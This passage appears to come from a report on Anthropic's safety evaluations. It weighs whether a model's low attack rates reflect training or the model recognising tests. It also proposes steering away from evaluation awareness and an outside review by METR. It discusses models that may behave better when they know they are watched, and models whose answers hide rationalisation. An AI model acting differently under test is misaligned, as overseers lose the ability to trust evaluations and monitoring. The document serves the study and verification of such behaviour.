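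The two explanations call for different responses. If training explains the low rates, Anthropic should keep expanding the tasks that teach models when to stop. The experiment with the mid-training checkpoint supports the training explanation, since both versions shared the same starting point, but the additional tasks might also have taught the model to recognise tests. If awareness of being tested explains the low rates, they are weak evidence about real use. More training might then only improve the scores, and the company would need more realistic tests and have to rely more on isolation and monitoring.

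Interpretability could help more here than it did with the hidden doubts, because researchers could change the model's evaluation awareness and measure the effect. They could steer a newer model away from evaluation awareness, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their study of NLAs, and count the attacks again. A large increase would suggest that the awareness had been limiting attacks. They would also need to steer with the same strength in unrelated directions, in case any disturbance of that size increases attacks.

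An outside review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, may also help. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. The reviewers could repeat the resampling experiments themselves if they were able to sample from the models, which Anthropic was discussing with METR in July. They would also need the activations, or someone at Anthropic to run the NLA for them, to find out how often it reports rationalisation in an honest answer.
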